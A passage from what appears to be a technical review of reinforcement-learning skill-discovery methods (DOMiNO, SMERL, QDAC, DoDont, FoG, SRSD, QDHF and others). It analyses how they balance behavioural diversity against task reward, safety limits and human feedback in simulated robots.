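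A tolerance still works when scores are negative or their zero point is arbitrary, cases that cause problems for DOMiNO's ratio. In one cheetah task, the best of five policies scores −72.3. A tolerance of 20 would set the minimum score at −92.3, but a ratio of 0.9 would set it at −65.1, which none of the five policies reaches. However, a tolerance depends on the scale of the reward, unlike a ratio.

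The switch also means that a policy gets no reward for being different until it performs well. By then, all the policies may have learned the same solution. Chen and colleagues tested this with DGPO, which uses two thresholds to train for variety first, then for the task, and then for variety again among policies that do the task well. In their simplest test, one agent starts in the centre of an area with four landmarks and has to reach any one of them, so there are four equally good solutions. In a harder test, three agents have to cover three landmarks without colliding, and there are two optimal solutions.

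DGPO found all the solutions in both tests, averaged over five runs. SMERL found one in each. Chen and colleagues attribute this to SMERL searching only around the first good solution. A plain sum of the task reward and DIAYN's reward found two of the four, and often only one of the two. RSPO, an older method that learns its policies one after another, also found them all but took 1.7 times as long in the easy test and 15 times as long in the hard one. When Chen and colleagues removed DGPO's early variety requirement, it found only one solution in the hard test.

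That last result is the best evidence that the order matters, because it compares two versions of DGPO. SMERL's failure is harder to interpret because Chen and colleagues used the same settings for all methods as far as possible, and Zahavy and colleagues had found that SMERL can lose all its variety when its weight doesn't suit the number of policies.

### Requiring the variety and maximising the reward

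*Quality-Diversity Actor-Critic* (QDAC; Grillotti, Faldor and colleagues, 2024) swaps DOMiNO's objective and constraint, maximising the task reward with variety as the constraint. The user chooses which features of behaviour may vary, such as the share of time each foot touches the ground, and z sets the requested value of each. For a two-legged robot, z = (0.1, 0.6) specifies a gait with the first foot on the ground 10% of the time and the second 60%. The policy has to bring its average features within a distance δ of z and, subject to that, walk as fast as possible with little energy.

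QDAC learns two critics, networks that predict what will happen if the policy continues. One predicts the total task reward, V, and the other predicts the average features, m. The policy maximises

(1 − λ)·V − λ·‖m − z‖

with λ between 0 and 1. Unlike DOMiNO's multipliers, λ comes from a network that takes the state and the request as inputs, so a difficult gait can have a higher weight than an easy one. The weight rises wherever the predicted features are more than δ from the request and falls elsewhere.

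Grillotti and colleagues tested QDAC on a simulated walker, ant and humanoid, with ten training runs per experiment. In one set of tasks, the robot earned reward for moving forward, but the user could request a backward velocity. QDAC learned to move backward on request even though each backward step reduced its reward. Three evolutionary methods in the comparison did not learn to do this.

The QDAC experiments also tested a version with a fixed λ in place of the adjustable one. The version of QDAC that learns a model of its surroundings followed requests better than this fixed-weight version on every task. The fixed-weight version earned similar task rewards but could execute a smaller range of gaits, missing those at the edges of the range. It did clearly worse in a task where the robot had to keep its feet at a given height, for which the constraint needed an unusually high weight.

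Fixed weights again did worse than constraints, but by much less than in the walker comparison. A likely reason is that QDAC rewards closeness to a fixed target, which a policy can satisfy partly or fully, whereas DOMiNO's main variety reward keeps growing with distance.

The reversal would be awkward if human approval replaced the task reward. A request for a rolling cheetah would then produce the most acceptable way of rolling, however bad, because QDAC has no minimum quality below which it rejects a request. *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities*, a 2025 extension of QDAC for a physical robot, adds a separate safety limit for every skill.

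### What the variety is worth when conditions change

Kumar and colleagues tested whether variety is useful by changing the conditions after training, since neither the distance between averages nor the number of solutions shows this. They put an obstacle in the robot's path, pushed one of its joints for a few steps or switched off some of its motors. They then tried each of five policies once under the new conditions and continued with the best one. Scores for the cheetah pushed with different forces show why trying several policies can help. Higher (less negative) scores are better.

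| Force | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Policy 3 | Policy 4 | Policy 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −86 | −87 | −133 | −77 | −72 |
| 300 | −223 | −357 | −398 | −1,239 | −424 |
| 500 | −869 | −528 | −284 | −1,196 | −670 |
| 900 | −1,249 | −1,238 | −1,425 | −1,264 | −1,283 |

Policy 5 is the best without a push but scores second worst at a force of 300. Policy 3 is the worst without a push and by far the best at 500. Keeping only the best policy from training would have meant discarding policy 3. At 900 all five do badly, and choosing among them gains almost nothing.

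Across three simulated robots and three kinds of change, SMERL was at least as robust as the same learning algorithm without a diversity reward. It also matched or beat simply adding the task and diversity rewards in most tests, but adding them worked better when the walker's motors failed and somewhat better when an obstacle blocked its path. Each result comes from only three training runs.

Kumar and colleagues also describe which changes such a set can prepare for. The best policy for the new conditions must perform nearly as well in training as the best training policy, and it must produce the same movements in both settings. A blocked path is the simplest case, because the detour already existed in training and was only slightly longer. They prove that every deterministic policy within the tolerance is the best one for some change of this kind, so none can be ruled out in advance. A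 finite set can still lack the policy that a particular change requires.

Zahavy and colleagues ran a larger test with 20 training runs. They changed the walker's body or its physics in five ways, including making its motors cut out at regular intervals. They tried each of ten policies ten times, then measured the best one over another 40 trials. DOMiNO matched a single policy trained only on the task when the changes were small, and earned roughly 1.5 to 2 times as much reward when they were large.

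A ratio can make a method look better than it is when the baseline's reward has fallen sharply. If a change cuts the single policy's reward from 900 to 200, a method that earns twice as much still gets only 400. DOMiNO's reward also fell as the changes grew, though more slowly than that of the other methods.

The experiment showed that the gain came from differences between the policies, not just from having ten attempts instead of one. Ten policies trained only on the task did no better than the single policy, because training produced the same behaviour ten times. The gain also didn't require 100 trials, since about 30 in total were enough to beat the single policy.

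SMERL did about as well as DOMiNO here when its weight b was 1. But Zahavy and colleagues had picked b = 0.5 because it looked best on the undisturbed task, and an engineer who doesn't know what will go wrong would have to choose b the same way. Both methods beat the fixed weights at many settings.

Which method adapts best also depends on what changes in the robot or its environment. In the QDAC study, one version of QDAC jumped higher hurdles than any other method, and another kept a humanoid walking with one knee motor completely disabled. DOMiNO did slightly better than QDAC when gravity changed.

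Like the experiment with the damaged six-legged robot, these tests provide little evidence about an unrestricted diversity reward. In Kumar and colleagues' experiments, agents trained with such a reward solved the task only occasionally.

### Safety critics

A minimum task reward doesn't prevent damage unless damage lowers that reward. *Safety-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2023) constrains safety directly. It studies robot arms, which a diversity reward encourages to move fast and forcefully, and uses no task reward during skill discovery. An earlier version, *Safety-Guaranteed Skill Discovery for Robot Manipulation Tasks*, uses a safety critic, a network that learns to predict violations of a user-supplied safety rule. Training discourages movements that the critic predicts will break the rule.

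Unlike a penalty on the current step, a critic can discourage a movement before it causes damage. An arm swinging towards a table breaks no rule until it hits the table, and by then it may be too late to stop.

A person can operate the robot by choosing and combining trained skills, and Kim and colleagues report that the resulting movements stay within the safety limits without further training. Staying safe is harder when skills are combined. HaSD's skills mostly avoided hazards, but a controller that switched between them still ran into some. Switching can start a skill from a posture that was absent from its training, where the critic's predictions may be poor. Because these predictions are learned and can be wrong, they do not guarantee safety, despite the word "guaranteed" in the earlier title.

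The size of the limit also matters less than the definition of cost. If an unsafe step costs 1 and a safe step costs 0, a limit of zero on the expected total rules out every unsafe step. If safe steps can have negative costs, a long run of them can offset a collision and keep the total within the same limit.

*SLIM* (2024) takes another approach to safe manipulation skills, using several critics for its different rewards, and presents this as a way to avoid searching for a good combination of weights. DOMiNO also predicts its two rewards separately, because training is more stable when each prediction can have its own scale. Separate critics help with differences in scale but don't by themselves set a minimum level of safety.

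### Replacing the task reward with human approval

The constraints in these studies come from task rewards or written rules. The walker's standing reward can be the same for a graceful posture and an alarming one, so DOMiNO counts both as successes, and its diversity objective favours learning both. Kumar and colleagues similarly note that SMERL learns several ways to maximise a reward, so its predictability depends on how well that reward matches what people want.

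The HaSD study ran SMERL on learned preferences, but none of these studies did the same with DOMiNO, DGPO or QDAC. Two features of DOMiNO could cause problems in such a test.

The first policy maximises the reward, and its score sets the minimum for the rest. With a learned reward, that policy may find a behaviour the reward model overrates. Suppose the best behaviour that people like scores 10, but the model gives 13 to some odd movement. At ρ = 0.9, the minimum rises from 9 to 11.7. Every policy that people like now falls below this minimum, and the multipliers push the whole set towards the odd movement.

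The multiplier also leaves most policies close to the minimum approval, because a policy above it could exchange the excess for variety. This is harmless when the task reward is exact. But if an approval model's errors are as often too high as too low, about half of the policies that appear to be exactly at the minimum would really be below it. An engineer could set the minimum higher to leave a margin, but would have to know how large the errors are.

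Choosing a policy after a change also requires trials. The simulator scored all 100 of DOMiNO's trials automatically and without risk. On a real robot with human approval as the standard, a person would have to judge the trials, and the robot would have to carry out the bad ones too. Cully and colleagues' method for choosing which gait to try next would reduce the number of trials, since it typically needed about eight.

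## Simulation experiments: shrinking the variety reward where behaviour is undesirable

DOMiNO and SMERL treat approval and diversity as separate rewards, so they need a rule to balance them. Multiplying the diversity reward by a desirability score replaces the separate approval reward and leaves only a fraction κ of the diversity reward in undesirable states. Most of the evidence comes from DoDont, which learns the score from videos, and FoG, which takes it from a foundation model, a large network trained on broad collections of text or images.

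### A smaller reward compared with a penalty

In the earlier cheetah example, a rolling step earned 0.9 for diversity and a running step earned 0.6. An engineer could discourage rolling either by subtracting 1 from its reward or by multiplying that reward by κ = 0.1.

| Size of the diversity rewards | Rolling with a penalty of 1 | Rolling with κ = 0.1 | Running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −0.1 | 0.09 | 0.6 |
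| 3 times larger | 1.7 | 0.27 | 1.8 |
| 10 times larger | 8.0 | 0.9 | 6.0 |

The penalty fails once the diversity rewards exceed about 3.3 times their original size. With κ = 0.1, rolling always earns 15% of what running earns.

METRA's reward can't grow like this, because its nominal maximum is 1 per step. A penalty can then work better than a score between 0 and 1, which can reduce the reward for progress through a hazard to zero but can't make it negative. Suppose a hazard ten steps wide blocks the robot's path, and going round it takes 30 extra steps that earn nothing. At κ = 0, the robot loses ten steps of reward by crossing and 30 by going round, so it crosses. With a penalty of 4 per step, crossing lowers its return by 40, so it goes round.

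### DoDont: a video classifier as a measure of distance

*Do's and Don'ts* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2024) introduced DoDont. (This is a different team from the Kim and colleagues who studied safety critics.) A user supplies videos of behaviour to copy and behaviour to avoid. A classifier learns to estimate the probability p that a pair of successive frames comes from a video of behaviour to copy. Its weights stay fixed after training.

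DoDont replaces METRA's limit of 1 on each change in φ with p, so a step that the classifier rates at 0.9 can move φ nine times as far, and earn up to nine times as much, as one rated at 0.1. Rescaling φ turns this into a simpler rule, which restores the limit of 1 and moves p into the reward:

p(s,s')·(φ(s') − φ(s))·z

The rescaling is only approximate because it assumes that neighbouring states have nearly equal scores, as Luan and colleagues note when they derive the same form for COLLIE. Yang and colleagues call the two forms equivalent for FoG, but FoG's score jumps between 1 and κ. At κ = 0, the rescaling would also divide by zero.

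The two forms can therefore affect unwanted movements quite differently. Suppose κ = 0 and the cheetah can get from one place to another by either running or rolling for ten steps. If the limit on φ depends on the score, rolling can change φ by at most 1, on the final step when the cheetah lands on its feet. Running connects the same two states, so it can't earn more than 1 either. In the multiplied form, running can earn up to 10.

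Kim and colleagues tested both forms on a simulated quadruped. With the score in the limit, running performance dropped early in training, and the robot took a long time to stand up again. They attribute this to delay, because the score can't affect the agent until φ has learned to satisfy the limit. Another reason may be that undesirable routes take little effort.

The multiplied form has its own loophole. Under METRA, a path that ends where it began earns nothing. But at κ = 0 in the multiplied form, a cheetah that runs 50 steps along a corridor, rolls back to the start and runs the 50 steps again earns 100, because rolling back loses no reward. Stopping at the end of the first run would earn only 50. On an open floor, the cheetah would do better to keep running, but a robot in a small room might learn the loop.

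### What DoDont learned

DoDont's standard setting for the locomotion tasks uses eight videos, four of behaviour to copy and four of behaviour to avoid, although the method needs fewer than eight according to the paper's abstract. Kim and colleagues trained each agent four times. Given videos of running to copy and of random movement to avoid, the quadruped learned to run upright, whereas with unguided METRA it mostly rolled. It also covered more ground with DoDont, since running took it further. The videos showed running in only a few directions, but the robot learned to run in all directions, even with only one video of each kind.

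In other tests, agents trained with DoDont ran without rolling or flipping and stayed in the safe half of the floor. They also completed more tasks than METRA agents in a simulated kitchen, where a large existing dataset replaced the four desirable videos. SMERL and DGPO used the same classifier as a task reward, and in the locomotion tests their agents learned to do little more than stand near the starting point. Both methods also used mutual-information rewards instead of METRA's, so comparing them with DoDont doesn't isolate the effect of multiplying.

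A better comparison added the classifier's output to METRA's reward instead of multiplying the two. None of the additive versions matched DoDont at avoiding the hazardous half of the floor, though Kim and colleagues concede that carefully tuning the weight might close the gap.

They also tried raising every score below 0.5 to 0.5, so that an undesirable step kept at least half of its diversity reward. The quadruped's running again got worse at first, and learning took much longer. This suggests that favouring good behaviour isn't enough if bad behaviour still earns a substantial reward.

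Making the eight videos took more work than their number suggests. For the desirable videos, Kim and colleagues trained an expert policy on the simulator's own task reward for more than two million steps and then filmed it. Someone had therefore already written a reward that produced good running. The researchers acknowledge that videos of the right robot in the right surroundings aren't readily available outside simulation.

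### FoG: a score from a written description

FoG uses text instead of videos. When the agent receives numerical readings such as joint angles, the engineer describes them to ChatGPT or Claude and asks for a short program that scores each state. For the cheetah, the program checked whether the body had tilted by more than 90 degrees. With this score the cheetah learned not to roll over, whereas under METRA it rolled over about half the time. The result supports the scoring rule more than the use of a language model, since an engineer could write the same one-line check.

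When the agent sees only camera images, FoG uses CLIP, a network that converts images and text into lists of numbers that can be compared. The user writes one phrase for desirable behaviour and one for undesirable, such as "stands normally" and "flips over". A state scores 1 if its image is closer to the desirable phrase and κ if it isn't. *Language Guided Skill Discovery* (Rho, Smith and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a language model to make skills differ more in meaning.

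Yang and colleagues set κ to 0 in their main experiments and trained each agent three times. These are the results for the camera-based cheetah:

| Method | Source of the score | Episodes with a flip |
|---|---|---|
| METRA | None | Over 70% |
| DoDont+ | Classifier trained on videos that CLIP had labelled | 50% |
| DoDont | Classifier trained on videos with correct labels | Over 35% |
| FoG | CLIP, applied during training | Fewest of the four |

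All four methods had similar coverage. An agent trained on CLIP's score alone learned only static postures. In FoG, the diversity reward gets the robot moving and the score affects how it moves.

The comparison with a hand-written score, a reward for running minus a penalty for flipping, is unclear because Yang and colleagues report its results inconsistently. In the text, they group it with the methods that produced little movement and few flips, but in a figure caption they list it among those that produced wide movement and frequent flips. Kim and colleagues had earlier found that the same kind of score worked poorly on the cheetah. They suggested that moving forward sometimes triggered the flipping penalty, which discouraged running altogether.

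### Why the DoDont classifier failed

DoDont's result in this comparison comes from tests on a simulated floor that changes colour from place to place, so that an agent with only a camera can tell where it is. Kim and colleagues had warned that a classifier might use these colours as a shortcut instead of the robot's body. In their own flipping tests, they trained the classifier on videos with a plain floor and gave the policy numerical readings.

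Yang and colleagues gave images of the coloured floor to both the classifier and the policy, because FoG works under those conditions. The classifier reached at least 97% accuracy on its training videos, which came from trained FoG agents, but it still relied on colour and made the errors described earlier. The comparison shows that FoG needs less information than DoDont, but not that FoG would prevent more flips if DoDont had the inputs its designers recommend.

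Luan and colleagues also tested how much the score matters. They compared COLLIE, a method with a hand-written score, and a version of DoDont that collected its own training clips as the ant explored. All three multiply METRA's reward by a score. The numbers below are safe cells minus unsafe cells, averaged over five runs.

| Score | Only the north is safe | Only a circle near the start is safe |
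|---|---|---|
| None (METRA) | −1,426 | −1,247 |
| DoDont's classifier | 1,307 | −428 |
| COLLIE's nearest labelled clips | 1,333 | 362 |
| Hand-written | 1,381 | 621 |

All three scores worked well in the first task. In the second, the ant guided by DoDont's classifier still visited far more unsafe cells than safe ones, so multiplying the rewards can't make up for a poor score.

### Random errors and consistent errors

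Yang and colleagues tested sensitivity to errors by reversing FoG's score, from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0, with probability b. The cheetah flipped more often as b increased. Coverage stayed at 29 until b reached 0.5, when it fell to 26.7.

If each error is independent, the test is closely related to changing κ. A desirable state scores 1 with probability 1 − b, so its average score is 1 − b. An undesirable state has an average score of b. The ratio between them works like a leftover factor:

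effective κ = b / (1 − b)

Errors in 10% of scores therefore have about the same average effect as κ = 0.11, and errors in 25% have about the same effect as κ = 0.33. At b = 0.5 the effective κ is 1, so the score contains no information and the agent receives half of METRA's reward.

Random errors partly cancel out over an episode, but consistent ones don't. Suppose a score is wrong for 5% of states, and those states are all one kind of flip. The agent can then earn the full diversity reward every time it does that flip. The noise test shows that FoG can tolerate scattered mistakes, but not that it would withstand a systematic one like the DoDont classifier's. Consistent errors may also explain why DoDont+ flipped more than FoG, although both scores originally came from CLIP. CLIP's labels were only about 70% accurate, and training a fixed classifier on them may have turned scattered errors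 into consistent ones.

### How small κ should be

Yang and colleagues tried κ = 0, 0.5 and 0.8 on the camera-based cheetah, and higher values led to more flipping. They also tried a graded score in place of 1 and κ, and it performed poorly. Its formula suggests why. Suppose an upright image has a similarity of 0.24 to the desirable phrase and 0.22 to the undesirable one, and the numbers are reversed for a flipped image. The graded score is

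e^0.24 / (e^0.24 + e^0.22) = 0.505

for the upright image and 0.495 for the flipped one. Flipping keeps 98% of the reward that standing would earn, so the agent has almost no reason to avoid it. The two-valued score turns the same small difference into 1 and κ.

Setting κ to 0 isn't always best, however. When the quadruped was trained not to flip, κ = 0 kept flips below 20%, but the robot stayed near its starting point. Raising κ to 0.1 eliminated the flips and greatly increased coverage. A small reward in bad states may help an untrained robot that often falls over. At κ = 0, it earns no reward while upside down until the step that puts it back on its feet, so it has little to learn from, whereas at κ = 0.1 it can still learn to move.

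The cheetah sweep didn't include 0.1, so κ = 0 may not have been the best setting there either. As with α, finding a good κ requires several training runs.

Requiring two behaviours at once made κ = 0 more restrictive. In one test, the cheetah received a score of 1 only when it stayed upright and avoided the right side of the floor. It learned not to flip but did not learn to avoid the right side. If an untrained robot meets each of two independent conditions half the time, it earns reward in a quarter of its states. With five such conditions, that share would fall to about 3%.

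### Coverage counts places and ignores postures

In the camera-based cheetah experiment, coverage is the number of one-unit sections of track that the robot's skills reach. A robot that runs, hops and somersaults to 29 sections has the same coverage as one that only runs to them. People removed an unwanted behaviour with almost no loss of coverage because the robot didn't need that movement to reach the sections, so the result doesn't show that its movements stayed as varied.

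The noise test illustrates this. At b = 0.5 the score gives no guidance about flipping, but coverage was slightly lower than with an accurate score. Coverage was exactly 29 in every other noise setting, which suggests the coverage measure may have reached its ceiling. Counting flips measures one aspect of posture, but it can't show whether the remaining skills use several upright gaits or only one.

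Flips are also sometimes wanted. Hussonnois and colleagues (2026) include a backflip among the skills their cheetah learned successfully. For a user who wants such movements, FoG's training would have removed useful variety without changing coverage.

A count of positions can also understate bad behaviour. In Luan and colleagues' version of the task, which gave the agent numerical readings, 89.2% of the cells visited by the agent trained with METRA counted as safe. Yang and colleagues had found that the same simulated robot rolled over about half the time when trained with METRA. The training setups differ, so the results aren't directly comparable, but a robot can flip often without adding many unsafe cells to the count.

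Yang and colleagues also trained a controller to reach goals using the finished skills. It learned faster with FoG's skills than with those of the other methods. But the goals were positions on the track, so this test couldn't detect a loss of varied movement either.

Hazardous areas create a clearer conflict, because avoiding them reduces the number of places a robot can visit. Yang and colleagues forbade the right side of the floor for the cheetah and one corner for the quadruped, and described the areas to CLIP by their colour. With FoG, the robots favoured the safe areas, but a hand-written score of 1 in safe areas and 0 in hazardous ones worked best. Kim and colleagues also found that a hand-written score worked best for avoiding an area. A learned score mainly adds errors when an engineer can state the rule exactly.

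These experiments measured safe coverage minus hazardous coverage, a combined score like the one in the COLLIE study, so they don't show how much a method reduced total variety to improve safety.

### Judgements by ten people

FoG's most distinctive use is for behaviour that is hard to define with a formula. Yang and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid with the phrases "stretched" and "twisted", and rewarded the twisted postures. Ten people then watched videos of ten FoG skills paired at random with videos of ten METRA skills, and picked FoG's as the more twisted 90% of the time. In a second test, a string held the humanoid upright and the requested behaviour was running. People picked FoG's skills as more like running 70% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random choices.

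These judgements show that the robot's behaviour matched the description, but not that people approved of it, since nobody asked the participants which behaviour they preferred or would accept. The participants also didn't judge how varied the skills were. The researchers assessed that from plots, which showed the robot moving in many directions under both methods.

### Scores that judge one moment at a time

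FoG scores each state separately, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that it may struggle when a behaviour has to be judged over a whole sequence of states. For example, a robot that swings its body to 85 degrees and slams back down never counts as flipped under a 90-degree rule. DoDont uses pairs of frames, which show the direction of movement but are too short to show a limp or a dangerous sequence of actions.

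A brief flip can also raise the total reward. Suppose the cheetah learns a 20-step movement that includes a flip and leaves it upside down for six steps. At κ = 0 it earns nothing for those six. If it earns 0.9 for each of the other 14, the total is 12.6, while 20 steps of running at 0.6 each earn 12. The cheetah would learn to flip even though the score correctly marks every upside-down state. Scoring the whole sequence could prevent this, but the cheetah would then receive its reward only at the end of the sequence.

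DoDont's classifier and FoG's phrases are also fixed during training, so a user who asks a robot not to flip may find out only afterwards that it has learned to drag itself along on its knees.

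## Experiments in which people define which differences count

FoG cuts the diversity reward in undesirable states but leaves METRA's measure of difference unchanged. Several other methods are based on the view that the measure itself causes part of the conflict between diversity and alignment. METRA gives about the same reward for rolling to a place as for running there, and DIAYN can count ten nearly identical poses as ten skills. Neither measure includes the distinctions people make. If people could say which differences matter, an agent might put less effort into variety nobody wants.

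A better measure of behavioural difference can remove only part of the conflict between diversity and alignment. People easily tell a flip from a run, so a diversity reward that matched human perception perfectly would still encourage the simulated cheetah to learn both. Someone must also judge which behaviours are acceptable, and the methods differ in how they obtain those judgements.

### Preferred regions

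*Controlled Diversity with Preference* (Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana, 2023) gives the example of a cooking robot that learns many uses for a kitchen knife, including harming people. Its method, CDP, trains a reward model on comparisons and rescales the model's scores to between 0 and 1. States that score above a threshold form the preferred region. A discriminator then gives each skill its own part of this region to reach.

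The agent can't map places it has never visited, so CDP alternates between exploring, collecting comparisons and redrawing the region. During exploration, the reward includes the approval score. In the final stage, the skills train only on log q(s|z), which is high when state s is typical of the part of the region assigned to skill z. The approval score was used earlier to choose these targets.

An agent can therefore reach a permitted goal in an unwanted way. For example, if the reward rises as the agent gets closer to its target and a hazard lies directly between them, going straight through the hazard earns more reward than a detour because it brings the agent closer sooner. Some of CDP's skills went through hazards in this way in the HaSD study.

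Hussonnois and colleagues trained a simulated cheetah with a preference for moving backward, using thresholds of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9. The skills' speeds varied most at 0.5. At 0.3, the preferred region included easily reached places near the start, and the skills covered only short distances. At 0.9, they went further but at similar speeds. The increase in variety from 0.3 to 0.5 was unexpected, but it was possible because training at 0.3 had fallen well short of the most varied set of skills available.

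CDP also changes the discriminator's input. When the discriminator received all the cheetah robot's joint positions and velocities, the robot learned no relevant skills. Hussonnois and colleagues then gave the discriminator the last hidden layer of the reward model, which holds the features the model uses to compute approval. With this input, the robot learned to move backward at a range of speeds, much as it did when an engineer limited the discriminator's input to velocity.

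This assumes that people want variety in the same features that predict their approval. If people judge only how far back the robot gets, training does little to make the reward model represent posture, so the skills may not vary in posture at all. The preferences in these experiments came from formulas, so the results don't show whether the features would match a real person's sense of difference.

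### Naming kinds of behaviour

Comparisons are awkward when someone wants several kinds of behaviour. A person who wants a robot to run and to jump has no good answer when asked which is better. If the answers happen to favour running, the agent may learn many ways to run but never learn to jump.

In April 2026, Hussonnois and colleagues presented a method based on names, Semantically Relevant Skill Discovery (SRSD). A person looks at a clip of 25 steps and decides whether it shows any relevant behaviour. If it does, they name the kind, and otherwise they mark the clip irrelevant. A network called the semantic predictor learns to reproduce these labels. It scores every step for every kind, adds up the scores over the clip and converts the totals into probabilities:

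P(kind c) = exp(S_c) / sum of exp(S) over all kinds, including "irrelevant"

S_c is the clip's total score for kind c. The formula resembles the Bradley-Terry model, but it compares several kinds for one clip instead of comparing two clips on one scale.

Part of each skill's input z is random, and the rest specifies one of the named kinds. SRSD divides the skills equally among the kinds, because training might otherwise concentrate on whichever was easiest to learn. At each step, the relevance reward is the logarithm of the probability that the predictor assigns to the skill's own kind. With four named kinds and the irrelevant class, a predictor that can't distinguish the classes assigns each a probability of 0.2, for a reward of −1.61. If the probability of the skill's own kind is 0.9, the reward is −0.11, and at 0.99 it is −0.01.

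Once a movement is clearly running, becoming a more typical run can add at most 0.11 to the relevance reward per step, while HaSD's learned reward has no such limit. The relevance reward therefore acts much like a yes-or-no score and puts little pressure on the agent to settle on one ideal run.

The policy maximises

exploration bonus + diversity reward + α × relevance reward

where α is the number of labels collected so far divided by the total budget. With 1,400 labels in sessions of 140, α rises by 0.1 per session. The simulated robots' sessions are 20,000 steps apart, so if every session is full, α reaches 1 after about 200,000 of the two million training steps. From then on, SRSD uses a fixed weighted sum.

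At the published settings, the diversity reward lies between −2 and 2, so changing behaviour can raise it by at most 4. The relevance reward falls below −4 when the predictor gives a step less than a 1.8% chance of belonging to the right kind. Compared with a step that clearly belongs, such a step loses more relevance reward than it could gain in diversity reward. However, the exploration bonus has no fixed maximum, so the total reward can still be higher for irrelevant behaviour.

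SRSD also chooses which clips to show. With random clips, only 15% of the labels for a four-legged robot and 2% of those for a one-legged hopper were for a relevant kind. SRSD groups clips by the predictor's current output, drops those predicted to be irrelevant and draws up to the same number from each remaining group. With this selection, more than half of the labels for every robot were for a relevant kind.

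### Why labels scale better than comparisons

Hussonnois and colleagues prove a proposition about how often a human answer is informative. Let |C| be the number of kinds, including the irrelevant class, and let p be the probability that a random clip is irrelevant. They assume that the relevant kinds are equally common. A label is informative if the clip is relevant, which has probability

1 − p

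however many kinds there are. A comparison has to concern one selected kind. It is informative if the first clip shows that kind and the second doesn't. With a = (1 − p)/(|C| − 1), the probability of this is

a × (1 − a)

which falls roughly as 1/|C|.

The proof uses an easier standard for labels than for comparisons, since a label counts if it concerns any relevant kind. Counting the useful answers for each kind applies the same standard to both. In this example, half the clips are irrelevant, and the 1,400 comparisons are divided equally among the kinds.

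| Named kinds | Informative labels | Informative comparisons | Useful labels per kind | Useful comparisons per kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 18.8% | 350 | 131 |
| 4 | 50% | 10.9% | 175 | 38 |
| 8 | 50% | 5.9% | 88 | 10 |
| 16 | 50% | 3.0% | 44 | 3 |

The number of labels per kind also falls as 1/|C|, but the number of useful comparisons per kind falls as 1/|C|². Labels therefore still have an advantage under the stricter count, and it grows with the number of kinds. Accepting the two clips in either order would double the comparison figures without changing the trend.

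The proof also does not count comparisons between two clips that both miss the target, although these can be informative if one clip comes closer and the person says so.

### Two to sixteen kinds

Hussonnois and colleagues tested the prediction in a circular room, where each kind of behaviour meant travelling to a particular sector. They used 2, 4, 8, 12 and 16 sectors and gave each method 1,400 simulated answers. They extended HaSD to accept a separate preference for each sector, then sampled 1,000 skills from each method.

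HaSD's coverage of the sectors became significantly worse once there were four or more. SRSD covered them more evenly and consistently. This agrees with the proposition, but the task suits labels particularly well. The underlying formula gives a reward only inside the sector, so comparing two near misses provides no information. A preference that gave partial credit for getting close might have helped HaSD.

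The results were less clear on simulated robots, which were a two-legged walker, a four-legged robot, a cheetah and a hopper. The relevant kinds of behaviour were the tasks in an existing benchmark, such as running. After training, Hussonnois and colleagues measured performance on each task for a random skill, for the best skill in a sample, and for the selected skill after about 96,000 more steps of training on the task's reward. They report the probability that SRSD beats another method on a randomly chosen task.

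This probability was clearly above one half against the methods without human feedback, but those methods had no information about the test tasks, whereas the simulated labels came from the tasks' own rewards. HaSD is the fairer comparison because it had similar information. SRSD was clearly better than HaSD after the extra training, but its advantage before that training was too small to be certain. The scores also measure task performance, not how many different ways the robot learned to run or whether people would approve of them.

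SRSD needed few labels to have some effect. Hussonnois and colleagues tested it with 40, 100, 400 and 1,400 labels. SRSD's randomly chosen skills did worse on the tasks when it had fewer labels, but even with 40 they did better than skills from ComSD, a skill-discovery method that uses no human feedback.

The researchers also supplied 400 labels themselves for a room with four sectors, which took about 20 minutes. These labels disagreed with the simulated ones 30% of the time, partly because the simulated labeller is random. It labels a clip relevant half the time if the clip earns half the reward needed for certain recognition. The rest of the disagreement is more worrying because it includes disputes over the edge of a sector, and many behaviours, such as walking and running, have no exact boundary between them as sectors do.

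### Judging similarity

People can also compare behaviours without naming them. In *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023) show a person three solutions and ask which of the last two is more like the first. From these judgements, their method, QDHF, learns a map that places similar solutions close together, so an engineer does not have to choose the axes. It then lays a grid over the map and keeps the best solution it finds for each cell, much as Cully and colleagues did with the gaits of their six-legged robot.

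In one test, a simulated arm had to reach as many positions as possible, and a formula computed similarity from the position of the arm's tip. Ding and colleagues sorted each method's final solutions into a separate grid of true positions. QDHF filled 59.9% of the grid's cells. Methods that learned their axes without feedback filled about 20%, and a search that used the true positions as its axes filled 79.5%. In a maze, the gap between QDHF and the search using true positions was larger, with QDHF filling 27.2% of cells and the other search 52.6%.

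Updating the map during the search mattered a great deal. A version that learned its map once, from random early solutions, filled only 34.1% of the arm's grid. The differences people notice among random early solutions are evidently a poor guide to the differences among skilled ones.

Ding and colleagues also asked 50 people to compare sets of generated pictures. For prompts that described a single thing, 66.7% of the answers picked QDHF's set as more varied and 58.4% preferred it, compared with 24.8% and 31.9% for ordinary sampling from the same image generator. People liked the extra variety, but more varied pictures of, for example, a bear in a national park gave them little to object to. With robots, a person can correctly judge two kinds of fall to be very different, and the grid would then keep the best example of each. QDHF uses a separate score for quality, which determines only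 which solution wins within a cell.

*Diversity from Human Feedback* (2023) presents a similar method and reports that its learned measure matched what people wanted much better than measures learned from data alone.

Rho and colleagues use a language model in place of a person. Their method measures how different two skills are by the distance between text descriptions of what the robot is doing. In simulations of robot arms, it found more diverse skills than five existing methods. A user can also steer it with a written prompt, for example to choose which areas a legged robot visits. The method can only measure differences that the descriptions mention. Two grips that differ only in force could get the same description, even if one crushes the object.

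### Changing one thing and leaving the rest alone

Colaço Carr and colleagues define which differences count with a list of variables that someone supplies in advance. They give each skill one variable to change and penalise other changes.

One of Colaço Carr and colleagues' gridworlds contains treasure that the agent can't collect without getting muddy. A muddy agent dirties every clean cell it crosses until it washes in a puddle. The task was to collect the treasure and reach a corner while dirtying fewer than five cells. Over 50 training runs per method, only agents with penalised skills succeeded. Agents using DUSDi's skills, which lack the direct penalty, took the treasure without washing. The researchers' own method also failed when they set the penalty to zero.

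The agent therefore had to be told which differences to pursue and also penalised for changing other things. The penalty covers only the listed variables, so the coffee cup would be unprotected if an engineer forgot to list it. The penalty also discourages changes that people would welcome, such as cleaning up old mud on the way.

### What a crowd agrees on

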